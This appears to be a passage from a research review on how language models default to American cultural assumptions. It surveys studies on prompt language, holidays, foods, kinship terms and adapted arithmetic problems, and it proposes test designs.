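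LocQA's comparison of base and tuned models covers more languages but fewer stages. The tuned models gave longer lists of answers than the base models, even though the three worked examples in the prompt each had a single short answer, such as "4" for the sum of 2 and 2. There is weaker evidence that these lists also make models treat countries with the same language more evenly. The correlation between the two changes was 0.47, which could be due to chance with only about a dozen models (p = 0.15). Larger models were more biased toward the US than smaller ones both before and after tuning, which again suggests that text prediction contributes to the bias.

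*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traced American and other varieties of English through the making of language models and also found effects at more than one stage. American English had an advantage in the text for both stages of training, in how models split words into tokens, and in the language they generated. The paper concerns the form of English more than facts about countries, but the same surplus of American text could lead models to default to both American spelling and American civic facts.

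*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) used its own measure of bias to compare the training stages of OLMo 3 7B. The share of bias rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 46.2% and 51.5% in the two later stages. In CROQ, by contrast, the later stages had smaller and less consistent effects. Both results could be correct because the measures differ, and a finding about when one bias appears may not hold for another.

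### Adding locations to the training text

If models learn American facts without a country attached, developers could try to attach one. An article's web address may reveal its country, but developers often discard the address when they reduce a page to plain text. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether keeping this information helps. They trained small models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. For some models, they put each article's web address, country and continent at the top. They trained the others on the same articles without these labels, keeping the model design and amount of text the same.

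Mukherjee and colleagues wrote 18,700 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the country. Of these, 17,000 name the country and 1,700 do not. One question that does not name it asks which pair of kindergarten programmes will appear in news about a province's plans for four- and five-year-olds. The expected answer is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States, though the word "province" is a hint, since the United States has states. Three annotators checked a sample, and a majority of them accepted 46 of the 50 questions that left the country out. Most of the four rejected questions had answers that did not really differ between the two countries.

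Each of these 1,700 questions has two versions, identical except for the location label above them. The main measure is how often a model switches correctly between the two. For example, it has to score "JK-SK" higher than "Pre-K-K" when the label is Canada, and lower when it is the United States. A model that always scores the American answer higher fails, although it would get half of the individual answers right.

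| Model size | Labels only with the question | Labels in training and with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labels in the training text helped by only 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points at the two model sizes. Model size made a much larger difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gain from labels could come from random differences between training runs, though it is in the same direction at both sizes. They report larger accuracy gains, of 6.7 and 9.2 points, on the questions that leave the country out. Those figures compare models that had labels both in training and with the question to models that had neither, so they include the benefit of telling the model where the question applies.

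The labels with the questions were explicit cues, in the terms of a matched-prompt test. The prompt for the larger model named the country and told the model to answer for that country and "not a different country". The models still failed to switch about three quarters of the time. MAPLE therefore tests whether a model can use a stated location. It doesn't show what happens to the default when the user states none, because the two versions of a question are then identical and no model can switch between them.

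The web address was the most useful label. Models given only the address as a label predicted unseen articles almost as well as those also given the country and continent. About 35% of the addresses ended in a country code such as ".uk", and many others probably revealed the country through the newspaper's name. But when the researchers left out all the articles from one continent, the models became worse at predicting news from there, with or without labels.

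Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the questions and labels to existing models, including two newer families. A small Gemma 4 model (E4B) switched correctly in 2.3% of pairs as a base model and in 23.2% after instruction tuning. Tuning made little difference to Qwen3.5. Its 2-billion-parameter model switched in more than 20% of pairs and its 4-billion-parameter model in less than 4%. The labels were formatted for the MAPLE models, which may have suited some of the others badly. Still, the Gemma result shows that tuning can make a model much better at using a stated country, although LocQA found that tuning also makes models mention the United States more often when the prompt doesn't state a country.

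## Changing the language of the prompt

Researchers often expect the language of a prompt to bring out local knowledge. The reasoning, given in *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), is that text in a culture's main language probably contains more knowledge about that culture than text in other languages, so a prompt in that language should draw on it. Veselovsky and colleagues tested how well this works by changing the language of a question and, separately, stating where the user lives.

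### Four versions of each question

Each question in their test has four versions:

| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?" | "I live in Turkey. Around here, what is ...?" |
| Turkish | The English question above, in Turkish | Both sentences, in Turkish |

The model chooses between two answers, here rakı (a Turkish aniseed spirit) and whiskey. One answer is always American, and the model is right if it picks the one that fits the country. Some models favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran every question in both orders and averaged the results. They used five languages, each paired with one country: English (the United States), Turkish (Turkey), Russian (Russia), French (France) and Bengali (Bangladesh).

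The questions come from four sets:

| Set | Items | What the model chooses | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,854 | The user's likely name, such as Sergey or Bill | Lists of common names, paired by gender and popularity |
| Cities | 3,380 | The user's likely home, such as Istanbul or Chicago | The 20 largest cities in each country |
| o1-distilled | 3,372 | Local food, drink, traditions and laws | Written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model |
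| CulturalBench | 1,368 | Customs, such as how people celebrate festivals | An existing benchmark, with the country names removed |

The seven models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Aya Expanse 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the base version of the smaller Llama. The explicit–implicit gap compares two of the four versions:

gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language with no country stated

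If a model picks the Turkish answer 90% of the time when asked in English after "I live in Turkey", and 60% of the time when asked in Turkish without that sentence, its gap is 30 percentage points.

### How large the gap was

The gap was usually above 10 points. Averaged over all five countries, it fell from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion one, and from 37 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 to 20 in the larger. But the American part of these averages involves no change of language, because it compares English prompts with and without "I live in the United States". Leaving it out makes the advantage of larger models clearer:

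| Model | Average gap in the four other languages | The same gap with one cultural word added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 44 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 16 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 33 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 5 |

For the last column, the researchers put the name of a local dish, currency, city or object in front of the local-language question. For Turkey, these words included "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" and "nazar" (a charm against the evil eye). Adding one word removed more than half of the gap in five of the seven models. Some of this may be simple matching, since "Istanbul" in front of a question about the user's home city nearly gives the answer. A placebo word with no link to any country would show how much of the improvement came from the word's cultural meaning.

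Since one sentence about the user's country improves the answers so much, a developer could add it to every prompt. To test how this would affect longer replies, Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 open-ended requests, from a bedtime story to an explanation of photosynthesis, and collected 30 replies to each. The replies were more alike when the prompt named a country. On a similarity measure based on embeddings, the score for the smaller Llama's replies rose from 0.301 to 0.332. The score for GPT-4o's rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, a change about the size of the uncertainty in each figure.

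GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the replies as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country. For Gemma 2 9B, the stereotyping score was about 0.01 or lower in every language without the country named, and ranged from 0.13 in Bengali to 0.40 in English with it. But the judge also rated the replies as more faithful to the culture in all five languages. Both changes could have the same cause, because a story with no cultural content can be neither stereotyped nor faithful. For example, when asked in English for "a local dish", Gemma gave a recipe for ribollita, a Tuscan soup. When told that the user lived in the United States, it gave one for shrimp and grits "with a little southern twist". The second recipe is more of a cliché, but only that one answers the question for an American. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people from these cultures should judge such replies, but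 they did not arrange this.

### A gap without an American default

A model with a strong American default should usually choose the American answer when the prompt names no country. With two options, its accuracy in the local language would then be well below 50%. Accuracy in the local language ranged from 54% to 78% across models, so on average every model chose the local answer more often than the American one. Gemma 2 9B and both versions of the smaller Llama scored 54% to 60%, which is close to guessing. Their large gaps show that the language of the prompt helped them little, but not that they preferred American answers.

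The results in plain English support this reading. Stating that the user lived in the United States raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points, although it should have made little difference if the models already defaulted to American answers. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English alone doesn't point to the United States because people use it everywhere. They also gave Gemma 2 9B a version of the test with five options, one from each country. In plain English, it chose the American option 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In French, it chose the French option 23% of the time. When the prompt stated the country, it chose correctly at least 84% of the time for every country.

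GPT-4o's score is also harder to interpret because the formula counts refusals as wrong answers, though declining to guess where a stranger lives is arguably the best response. When the prompt gave no context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. If it refused at these rates in plain English, refusals would make up about a third of its replies to the American items, enough to explain its whole 34-point gap. GPT-4o refused somewhat less often in the other languages, so refusals probably explain less of its gaps there.

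The average also depends on the mix of questions. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B from a later part of the study, which used slightly different prompts:

| Set | No country stated | Country stated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 47% | 100% | 53 points |
| Names | 55% | 91% | 36 points |
| o1-distilled | 48% | 84% | 36 points |
| CulturalBench | 74% | 88% | 14 points |

Items about names and cities make up 60% of the total, and both kinds require the model to guess something about the user, though few people ask a chatbot to guess their name. The difference was much smaller for CulturalBench, although its questions may still contain other hints after the researchers removed the country names.

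### What the fourth version adds

The gap compares prompts that differ in two ways, because one is in English and states the country, while the other is in the local language and does not. A model could do worse on the second prompt because it assumes the wrong country, or because it is less capable in that language. The version in the local language *with* the country stated can separate these explanations:

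gap = [accuracy(English, country) − accuracy(local language, country)] + [accuracy(local language, country) − accuracy(local language, no country)]

The first bracket changes only the language, so it measures what the model loses by working in the local language when it has been told the country. The second changes only whether the prompt states the country. Here are two invented models with the same gap of 30 points:

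| | English, country stated | Local language, country stated | Local language, no country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 60% |
| Model B | 90% | 62% | 60% |

Model A's score drops 2 points when the prompt switches to the local language and another 28 when the prompt no longer names the country. It can answer in the local language but doesn't assume the local setting, so its developer could include the user's location in the prompt. Model B's losses are reversed, so telling it the location would hardly help, and it needs more training in the language. Model A's 28-point drop could include refusals and guesses as well as American answers, so a researcher also has to check what the model answered instead.

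The largest gap in the study, 68 points for Aya Expanse in Bengali, may partly be a Model B case. Even if Aya answered every question correctly in English, it was right on at most 32% of the questions in Bengali, far below chance, so it must often have chosen the American answer or given no valid answer. Aya's developer, Cohere, designed the model for 23 languages, which don't include Bengali.

Veselovsky and colleagues ran all four versions, but their gap figures exclude the local-language version that states the country. Gemma 2 9B may resemble Model A. To study its internal activations, the researchers used translated prompts because these gave the most consistently local answers once the country was stated.

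### Evidence from newer models

Newer models seem to lose little accuracy when they estimate social norms in the local language. Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every prompt and compared English with the local survey language for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Using the local language reduced the average error of the four models by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. It also made the estimated differences between societies larger, which brought them closer in size to the real ones. But in a smaller test that paired each of four societies with each of four languages, the added differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models.

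*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) comes closest to repeating the two-by-two design with newer models. Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two model judges scored the advice from 1 (collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (individualist). The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the study measures how far each cue changes the advice rather than a gap in accuracy.

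In all three models, stating the country in English changed the advice more than translating the question did. Both effects are uncertain because they were measured against plain English prompts, which had only ten replies per model. Once the prompt stated the country, the language made little further difference. Switching from English to the local language moved Claude's average score 0.14 points towards collectivism, and moved Gemini's 0.14 points and GPT-5.4's 0.09 points the other way. The p-values were 0.017, 0.034 and 0.097 respectively, so none of these shifts is significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, though Claude's narrowly misses.

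Language can have a larger effect on other tasks, even when the prompt names the country. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* had eight models, including GPT-5.1, write scripts and other media about people in certain jobs, such as an Indian person doing a particular job. The skew towards men was much smaller, and not significant, when prompts about the same countries were in English rather than Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba. The local language moved the stories further from what local people had reported in a survey, which is the reverse of what researchers hope a local-language prompt will do.

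### Why language is a poor proxy for culture

A prompt's language isn't enough to identify the user's country. Veselovsky and colleagues pair Bengali with Bangladesh, but tens of millions of people in India speak it too. Their two-option questions can't reveal this problem, because a model that answers every Bengali prompt as if the user lived in Bangladesh will always score higher than one that gives the American answer. A better test would include an option from the Indian state of West Bengal.

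Eriksson and colleagues could compare two countries in the same language, because the survey used the same Arabic text in Algeria and Saudi Arabia. The prompts named the country, but none of the four models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. The prompt language could not have helped the models distinguish the countries, because it was the same for both.

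Many users also write in a language other than the one a researcher would assign to their country. The gender study covered India, Kenya and Nigeria partly because a high proportion of people there converse in English. A test that uses Hindi to represent India misses Indians who write to chatbots in English, and the model may treat them as Americans. Jeripity Venkata used English as the local language for Nigeria, so his study can't separate the effects of language and country there.

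Veselovsky and colleagues recognised that they had treated language and country as interchangeable, and tried replacing "I live in Turkey" with "I am currently speaking Turkish". Stating the language raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 89%, the same as stating the country. Both Gemma models and the larger Llama came close to the scores they achieved when the prompt stated the country. The smaller Llama improved only from 56% to 65%, compared with 90% when the prompt stated the country.

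The explanation for these results depends on the language of the questions, which the description of the experiment does not make clear. The sentence would give the model new information in an English prompt, but in a Turkish prompt it would only repeat what the language already shows. The improvement would then mean that the model could recognise the language but used that information only when the sentence was added. In both cases, the model would still be inferring a country from a language, which works in this test because the answer key has only one country for each language.

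Changing the prompt's language also may not bring out a consistent set of cultural habits. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts on tasks based on research into how people from different cultures see and reason. When models generated landscapes, the content differed with the language as expected, but the spatial framing did not. The results of a scene interpretation task contradicted the expectation.

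Researchers can also write a prompt in one country's language and instruct the model to take another country's perspective. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combined English and Chinese prompts with an American perspective, a Chinese perspective or no assigned perspective. When a prompt in Chinese asks for an American perspective, researchers can see whether the language or the instruction has more influence, which they can't do when both match the same country.

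### When a translation becomes a different prompt

Matched prompts should differ in only one detail, but translation changes every word and sometimes what the question is about. The usual Japanese word for a pumpkin, *kabocha*, is also the name of the green-skinned variety, so "What colour is a pumpkin?" asks about a slightly different vegetable when translated into Japanese. This makes GPT-4o's answer of "orange" harder to justify, but it also means that the English and Japanese questions are not exactly equivalent.

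Grammar can also change the task. Hindi verbs often indicate gender, so a writer may have to decide whether a character is a man or a woman where an English writer could leave it open. This may have contributed to the skew towards men in the Hindi stories, but it can't explain the skew in Swahili or Yoruba, which do not mark gender in this way.

Other sentences have several good translations with different social meanings. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) had a language model translate five English emails, including a refusal and an apology, into Japanese using three different prompts. One only requested a translation, another described the recipient's cultural background, and the third explained Japanese norms of communication. Japanese speakers then rated how appropriate each version was. Researchers who translate a prompt also choose between such versions, often without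 noticing. A literal translation may sound rude or foreign, while an adapted one adds cultural cues that the English version doesn't have.

Translation errors can also make the explicit–implicit gap look larger than it is. Veselovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate all their questions. A mistranslation would lower accuracy in the local language but not in English, so the gap would grow even if the model's default stayed the same. Mor-Lan and colleagues reduced this risk in LocQA by choosing questions that were easy to translate and having a second annotator check every translation.

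Even a good translation can change the length of the answer. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, gave five models 68 questions in English or Norwegian and had them reply in either language. On average, English replies were 37% shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian instead of English, and Norwegian replies were 41% shorter when the prompt was in English instead of Norwegian. Replies were shorter whenever the prompt and the reply were in different languages, so Norwegian itself can't be the cause.

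Researchers sometimes ask questions in many languages but request English replies so that one judge can read them all. If this makes the replies shorter, they have less room for lists of countries, which could lower a score like LocQA's without any change in the model's default. Researchers can avoid this by letting the model reply in the language of the prompt. They can also test the same models on translated questions with no cultural content, such as simple arithmetic. If accuracy on these questions falls by 10 points in Bengali, a similar fall on the cultural questions is weak evidence of a foreign default.

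## Holidays, foods and family structures

A model's answers about everyday customs can also reveal a cultural default. If someone asks in Korean for ten public holidays and the list includes Thanksgiving on the fourth Thursday of November, the model has used the American calendar. The Korean harvest holiday, Chuseok, follows the lunar calendar.

### Holidays

In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran this test on three OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. They asked for ten public holidays, changing only the language of the request, and did the same for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. An item earned a point if it belonged to a culture that uses the language of the prompt, so Thanksgiving counted in English but not in Chinese, and New Year's Day counted in every language.

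ChatGPT averaged 7.3 points out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. The list of holidays it gave in Chinese included St. Patrick's Day, Halloween, Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July.

The average is low partly because some questions are weak tests of a cultural default. In the nine other languages with detailed results, ChatGPT averaged 3.9 for holidays but 0 for songs and celebrities. The request for ten songs doesn't specify local ones, and a listener in France may well want songs in English. Even a list of holidays can reasonably cover several countries, and ChatGPT's English list included Diwali and Bastille Day.

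The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-003, averaged 7.6 for holidays in those nine languages, about twice ChatGPT's score. GPT-4, the newest, averaged 3.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later models scored lower because they had more safety training, most of it in English, but they didn't test this.

Naming the culture almost eliminated the problem. When the prompt began with "In the culture of" and the name of the language, ChatGPT's average score in languages other than English rose from 1.4 to 9.9, which shows that the model could produce local items but had not done so by default. A vaguer instruction, to consider the culture associated with the language of the question, produced an average of only 1.1 in those languages. It also cut the English score from 7.3 to 2.0, apparently because ChatGPT often replied that it had no specific culture.

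The same phrase worked less well for opinions. The researchers gave the models statements from a values survey and a political quiz in six languages, then measured how far the answers were from those of people in the matching countries. Naming the culture reduced the average distance for ChatGPT's non-English answers from 0.39 to 0.24 on the values survey, and from 0.25 to 0.15 on the quiz. Even then, its answers were closer to those of people in English-speaking countries, at 0.12 and 0.11. Wang and colleagues think opinions require deeper cultural knowledge than holidays do. Another possibility is that developers train models to hold to certain positions. In English, Chinese and Arabic, ChatGPT strongly disagreed that homosexuality is never justifiable.

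These results are from old models. The newer models in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* almost never relied on American rules when prompted in Chinese. However, those prompts were about institutions, so prompts about holidays could still give a different result.

### Foods

Programs had American defaults long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson represented common knowledge as scripts, typical sequences of events that a program could use to fill in what a story left out. Their restaurant script included leaving a tip, so a program using it would infer that a diner in Tokyo had left one, although people in Japan don't usually tip.

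*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) is a set of 184 questions about tipping, utensils and other food customs, each with two answers, one of them American. The question "While eating, when does one drink soup?" names no country, and its answers are "before the main dish" (United States) and "after the main dish" (China). A second version implies the country by specifying Cantonese seafood soup, and a third names it.

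The study tested seven models from the BERT family, an older kind of model that can score possible answers but can't hold a conversation. Six of the seven preferred the American answer on most of the 31 underspecified questions, and the large RoBERTa model chose it 90% of the time. That model was right on only 23% of the questions that named another country. Guessing would have got about 50% right, so the model favored the American answer even when the prompt ruled it out.

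The test is small, and many of its questions differ only in a dish or a city, so its 31 underspecified questions provide less evidence than 31 unrelated ones would. The answer key is also uncertain for some customs. Two annotators from India agreed on only 76% of the Indian questions. They disagreed about tipping, which varies across the country.

*Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models match dishes to their ingredients. Each model completed sentences such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with ..." by ranking possible ingredients. The English test covered 1,549 dishes from 14 countries and took the correct ingredients from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. The name of the dish already suggests a country, so the test measures knowledge more than defaults.

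The paper reports a pronounced bias towards American food, but its figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the eight models averaged 22.0 for American dishes and 22.2 for Indian ones, compared with 18.2 for Chinese and 7.4 for Russian. When people familiar with each cuisine rated the ingredients that Llama 3 chose, they accepted 72% of those for British dishes, 70% for American, 69% for Chinese and 45% for Russian. Different people rated each country, so the small differences between the British, American and Chinese ratings mean little.

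Adding the country to an English prompt ("In China, mapo tofu is ...") generally improved the scores, but changing the language didn't have the same benefit. In a comparison of six languages on the same dishes, Llama 3 did best in English for every country, including China and Russia. An English sentence with the dish's name in another language scored lower than one entirely in English, but higher than one entirely in the other language.

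When Llama 3 chose a wrong ingredient for an Italian dish, it chose pasta 47% of the time. For French dishes, 45% of its wrong choices were butter. The model probably recognised the cuisine and guessed a typical ingredient. If researchers check only whether an answer is Italian, they will count "pasta" as successful adaptation even when the dish contains no pasta. Stereotyped food answers also appear in BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge.

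### A person having dinner

A model's defaults can also appear in its stories, where it has to invent the details. Zhao and colleagues used their neutral, name-cued and country-cued prompts to request short texts, for example about "a person having dinner". They collected 500 replies to each prompt from each of seven models.

GPT-4o-mini picked out the foods, and a program looked them up in Wikidata. Each entry has the same identification number in every language, so spaghetti counts as the same food in a Thai reply and a German one. The program also checked each entry's category, to distinguish a lemon from a film called *Lemon*, and then recorded the food's country of origin.

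If 60% of the foods in a model's neutral Turkish replies come from Turkey, the model is using the language as a cue, whereas a large share from the United States shows an American default. Zhao and colleagues use Llama 3 to illustrate their results across all six of their subjects, which include food, clothing and books. Its neutral replies contained local items and some from China, Italy and the United States. Naming the country usually increased the share of matching items, and a typical first name increased it less.

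A food's origin is an imperfect guide to where a story is set. Spaghetti counts as Italian even if the character eating it lives in Ohio, so some of the Italian items may reflect an American or international default. A dinner of grilled chicken and vegetables has no clear country of origin, but it could still reflect an American default.

Zhao and colleagues also found that naming a country helped most in English. This could be partly because Turkish replies already contain many Turkish items, so the words "from Turkey" can add fewer of them than in English. That doesn't explain why English would also do better than German for a story about Turkey, a pattern that fits the English advantage in the ingredient test.

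The prompt's language affected which items the models named, even when the subject stayed the same. Overlap between languages was the number of items that appeared in both divided by the number of different items in either. The average ranged from 0.11 for Mistral to 0.21 for the larger Llama 3, so most of the items changed with the language. Replies within one language could be extremely repetitive. In one set of English replies about books and the United States, *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared 499 times out of 500.

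### Who brought the eggs?

Repetition like this matters to teachers who use models to adapt school problems. Each adapted problem may look fine on its own, even when a whole workbook repeats the same few names and foods. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, tested for this with 60 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate each problem and adapt it for students in India (Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi), Pakistan (Urdu and Sindhi) or Italy (Italian and Sicilian). The prompts named both the country and the language. Across the 1,260 adapted problems, the researchers recorded 6,489 instances in which a model changed or kept a detail such as a name, food or place.

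They measured variety with entropy, which is higher when a set has many different values and uses them evenly:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of each value. If eight problems use eight different names, the entropy is 3 bits. If their translations use four names twice each, it is 2 bits.

Variety fell in all 21 combinations of model and language, by an average of about 0.2 bits per category. The decline was largest for personal names, at 2.64 bits, which is like going from 50 equally common names to eight. Culinary practices lost 0.46 bits and many other categories barely changed, so the finding is weaker for foods and practices than for names.

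The method may exaggerate some of the losses. The researchers translated the adapted details back into English with Google Translate before counting them, which could merge different local words. This might explain why the measured variety of life events such as weddings fell by 0.59 bits even though the models kept 93% of them unchanged. For example, if the local words for "wedding" and "marriage" both came back as "marriage", measured variety would fall without any cultural substitution.

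Some of the repetition in names may come from giving a model one problem at a time. A model that picks the most likely Italian girl's name each time will repeat it, while a person writing a workbook can see which names they have already used. Giving a model all 60 problems at once would test this. The audit also has no human adaptations for comparison, so it can't show whether teachers would produce more variety.

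The egg hunt in the title comes from the Urdu and Sindhi versions. Models replaced Easter with Eid, a Muslim festival, but kept the hunt, which isn't an Eid tradition. Models can also get details wrong without carrying them over from another culture. In a scene from *TALES* (2025), a study of model-written stories, people light a bonfire at sunset for Sankranti, an Indian harvest festival. An annotator corrected the time, explaining that people light it early in the morning.

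Suchdev and Lovato also report that models used "the Bangladeshi taka" in 77 of 101 references to money in the Bengali versions, although the prompt specified India. This is doubtful evidence of a default to Bangladesh, because Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and Indian banknotes carry that word in Bengali. Only a sign such as the Bangladeshi currency symbol would show that the model had chosen the wrong country. Neither annotator knew Bengali, though they consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases. Suchdev and Lovato's other example is a problem that mentions "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh, but its author, Rabindranath Tagore, also wrote India's anthem, and Bengalis in both countries know his songs.

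### Weddings, uncles and households

There is little evidence on which family structures models assume. A direct test would ask for help with "my family" and record whom the model includes, but most studies state the household or the country in the prompt. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Household Energy Modeling* (2025) requests five types of family for each of six named countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) places its robot in a multigenerational home and names the country where it works. *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?* (2024) includes questions about moving elderly parents to a nursing home, but tells ChatGPT to answer as a Hausa speaker. These designs can test a model's knowledge or judgement, but not which family it assumes.

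*WebGPT* (2021) analysed 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from an OpenAI model that could search the web. The answers tended to describe a Western wedding, often an American one. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included a typically Western detail. When the question specified a Vietnamese wedding, the model usually described one, so its Western default was not simply due to ignorance of other customs.

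Models may also default to one kind of couple. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), GPT-4's wedding stories featured only heterosexual couples. Comparing countries alone would miss this default if it were the same everywhere.

Words for relatives provide another test, because some languages require distinctions that English leaves out. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is *tau*, a father's younger brother is *chacha* and a mother's brother is *mama*. When someone asks in English for a Hindi birthday message to "my uncle", the model has to pick a relative, offer several versions or ask which uncle the user means. If it always writes *chacha*, its default is the father's younger brother.

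Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, included such requests in a test of five open models in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. They scored each reply against a single expected term even when several were valid, so they left these requests out of their main results. Their totals imply that about 33% of the replies matched, but this doesn't reveal a default, because a model that always wrote *chacha* would be marked right or wrong depending on which uncle the answer key specified.

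In the main results, where prompts specified the relative (such as "my father's elder brother"), the share of messages with an accepted term ranged from 24% for Llama 3.3 to 72% for GLM-5.1. Choosing a term was much easier than writing one. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly from four options 91% of the time but used an accepted term in only 36% of its messages about the same relatives. The wrong options often referred to quite different relatives, which made them easier to eliminate.

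In Hindi, the models did 43 percentage points better on average with relatives on the father's side than with the corresponding relatives on the mother's side. GPT-OSS-120B used the word for a father's mother in a message to a mother's mother. This looks like a default towards the father's family that persists even after the prompt has ruled it out. The difference was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B but only 3 for GLM-5.1, so it isn't common to all models.

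Tamil was a useful control because it has the same word for both grandmothers and for several other pairs of relatives. Scores for those pairs still differed by 9 points on average, which gives an idea of the noise. The Korean scores are harder to interpret because the scoring program accepted any reply that contained the expected term. The Korean word for a mother's mother, *oe-halmeoni*, contains the word for a father's mother, *halmeoni*, so a message to the mother's mother could count as correct when the father's mother was expected, but not the reverse.

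Advice about families may also lean towards one culture. Jeripity Venkata compared models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey results from ten countries. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys on his five-point scale, and the gap was wider for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles. But someone who asks for help with a marriage may not share the average view in their country, so good advice need not match a survey. In the study by Chang and colleagues, metaphors for family showed no significant lean towards the United States.

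### A family asks for a budget

A matched set could test the assumption about households directly. Each prompt begins, "Please write a monthly budget for us. Six of us live together", and ends, "Two of us work, and we never manage to save." Only the middle changes:

| Version | Description of the household |
|---|---|
| Couple with children | a couple and their four children |
| Three generations | a couple, their two children and two grandparents |
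| Unspecified | all one family |

The number of people and earners stays the same, because a larger household would need a different budget in any culture. The prompt also leaves out names and currencies, which could suggest a country. These are some possible replies:

| Version | What the model does | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | Asks who the six people are, or uses headings that suit any household | No visible default |
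| Unspecified | Allows for four children's school costs | Default to a couple with children |
| Unspecified | Allows for the grandparents' medicine | Default to three generations |
| Couple with children | Includes childcare and school costs | Sensible adaptation |
| Three generations | Asks about pensions and whether the grandparents look after the children | Sensible adaptation |
| Three generations | Treats the grandparents as temporary guests | Default persists despite the prompt |
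| Three generations | Gives the budget in rupees | Unsupported guess about the country |

Some of the advice should be the same in all three versions. For example, the amounts should add up to the household's income, and a recommendation to build an emergency fund should still appear when the household includes grandparents.

A missing item is weaker evidence than an added one. If the budget for the unspecified family doesn't mention medicine, the model may have assumed a couple with children, or it may have written a short list. Asking for a separate line for each person would show whom the model assumed was in the family, but it would also make the model less likely to ask who lives there. Researchers could run the test with and without that request.

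Testers should record assumptions about the household and the country separately. A "college fund" suggests both that the household has children and that parents in that country save for tuition. If the model also adds one in response to a prompt about a three-generation household, it may have an American default without assuming a particular kind of family.

Naming a country would make the test harder to score, because a country's usual arrangements don't determine who lives in one home. The scoring guide for China in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child safety benchmark, penalises replies that name only parents as adults a child can trust, because grandparents are often the main caregivers. This corrects one default but could introduce another, that Chinese households include grandparents. Another prompt could test for this by saying that the user lives in China with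 a spouse and four children and has no living parents. A budget that still included the grandparents' medicine would reflect the stereotype rather than the user's description.

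## Arithmetic problems with the cultural details replaced

School arithmetic has an advantage over budgets and birthday messages as a test because each problem has one correct answer. In the chocolate-bar problem, each box holds 8 bars whether the sellers are Lisa and Peter or Momna and Yusra. As long as the swap doesn't change the problem, the correct answer stays the same, and a program can check whether the model gives it in both versions.

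Two teams have run this test with GSM8K problems, and both found that models usually do worse after the cultural details are replaced. It is less clear why, or whether the lower scores are evidence of a cultural default.

### Six countries and 14 models

Karim and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) adapted 1,198 problems to six countries without changing the numbers. They tested 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model tried each problem three times, and they counted a problem as solved only if all three answers were right.

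Every model did worse on every adapted version than on the originals. The table gives the falls in percentage points:

| Version | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 1.8 | 0.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4.0 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Moldova | 1.9 | 0.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.8 (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B) |
| Suriname | 2.3 | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4.3 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Solomon Islands | 2.3 | 0.8 (GPT-4o) | 6.3 (Phi-3 Medium) |
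| Pakistan | 2.5 | 0.3 (Mistral Saba) | 5.5 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
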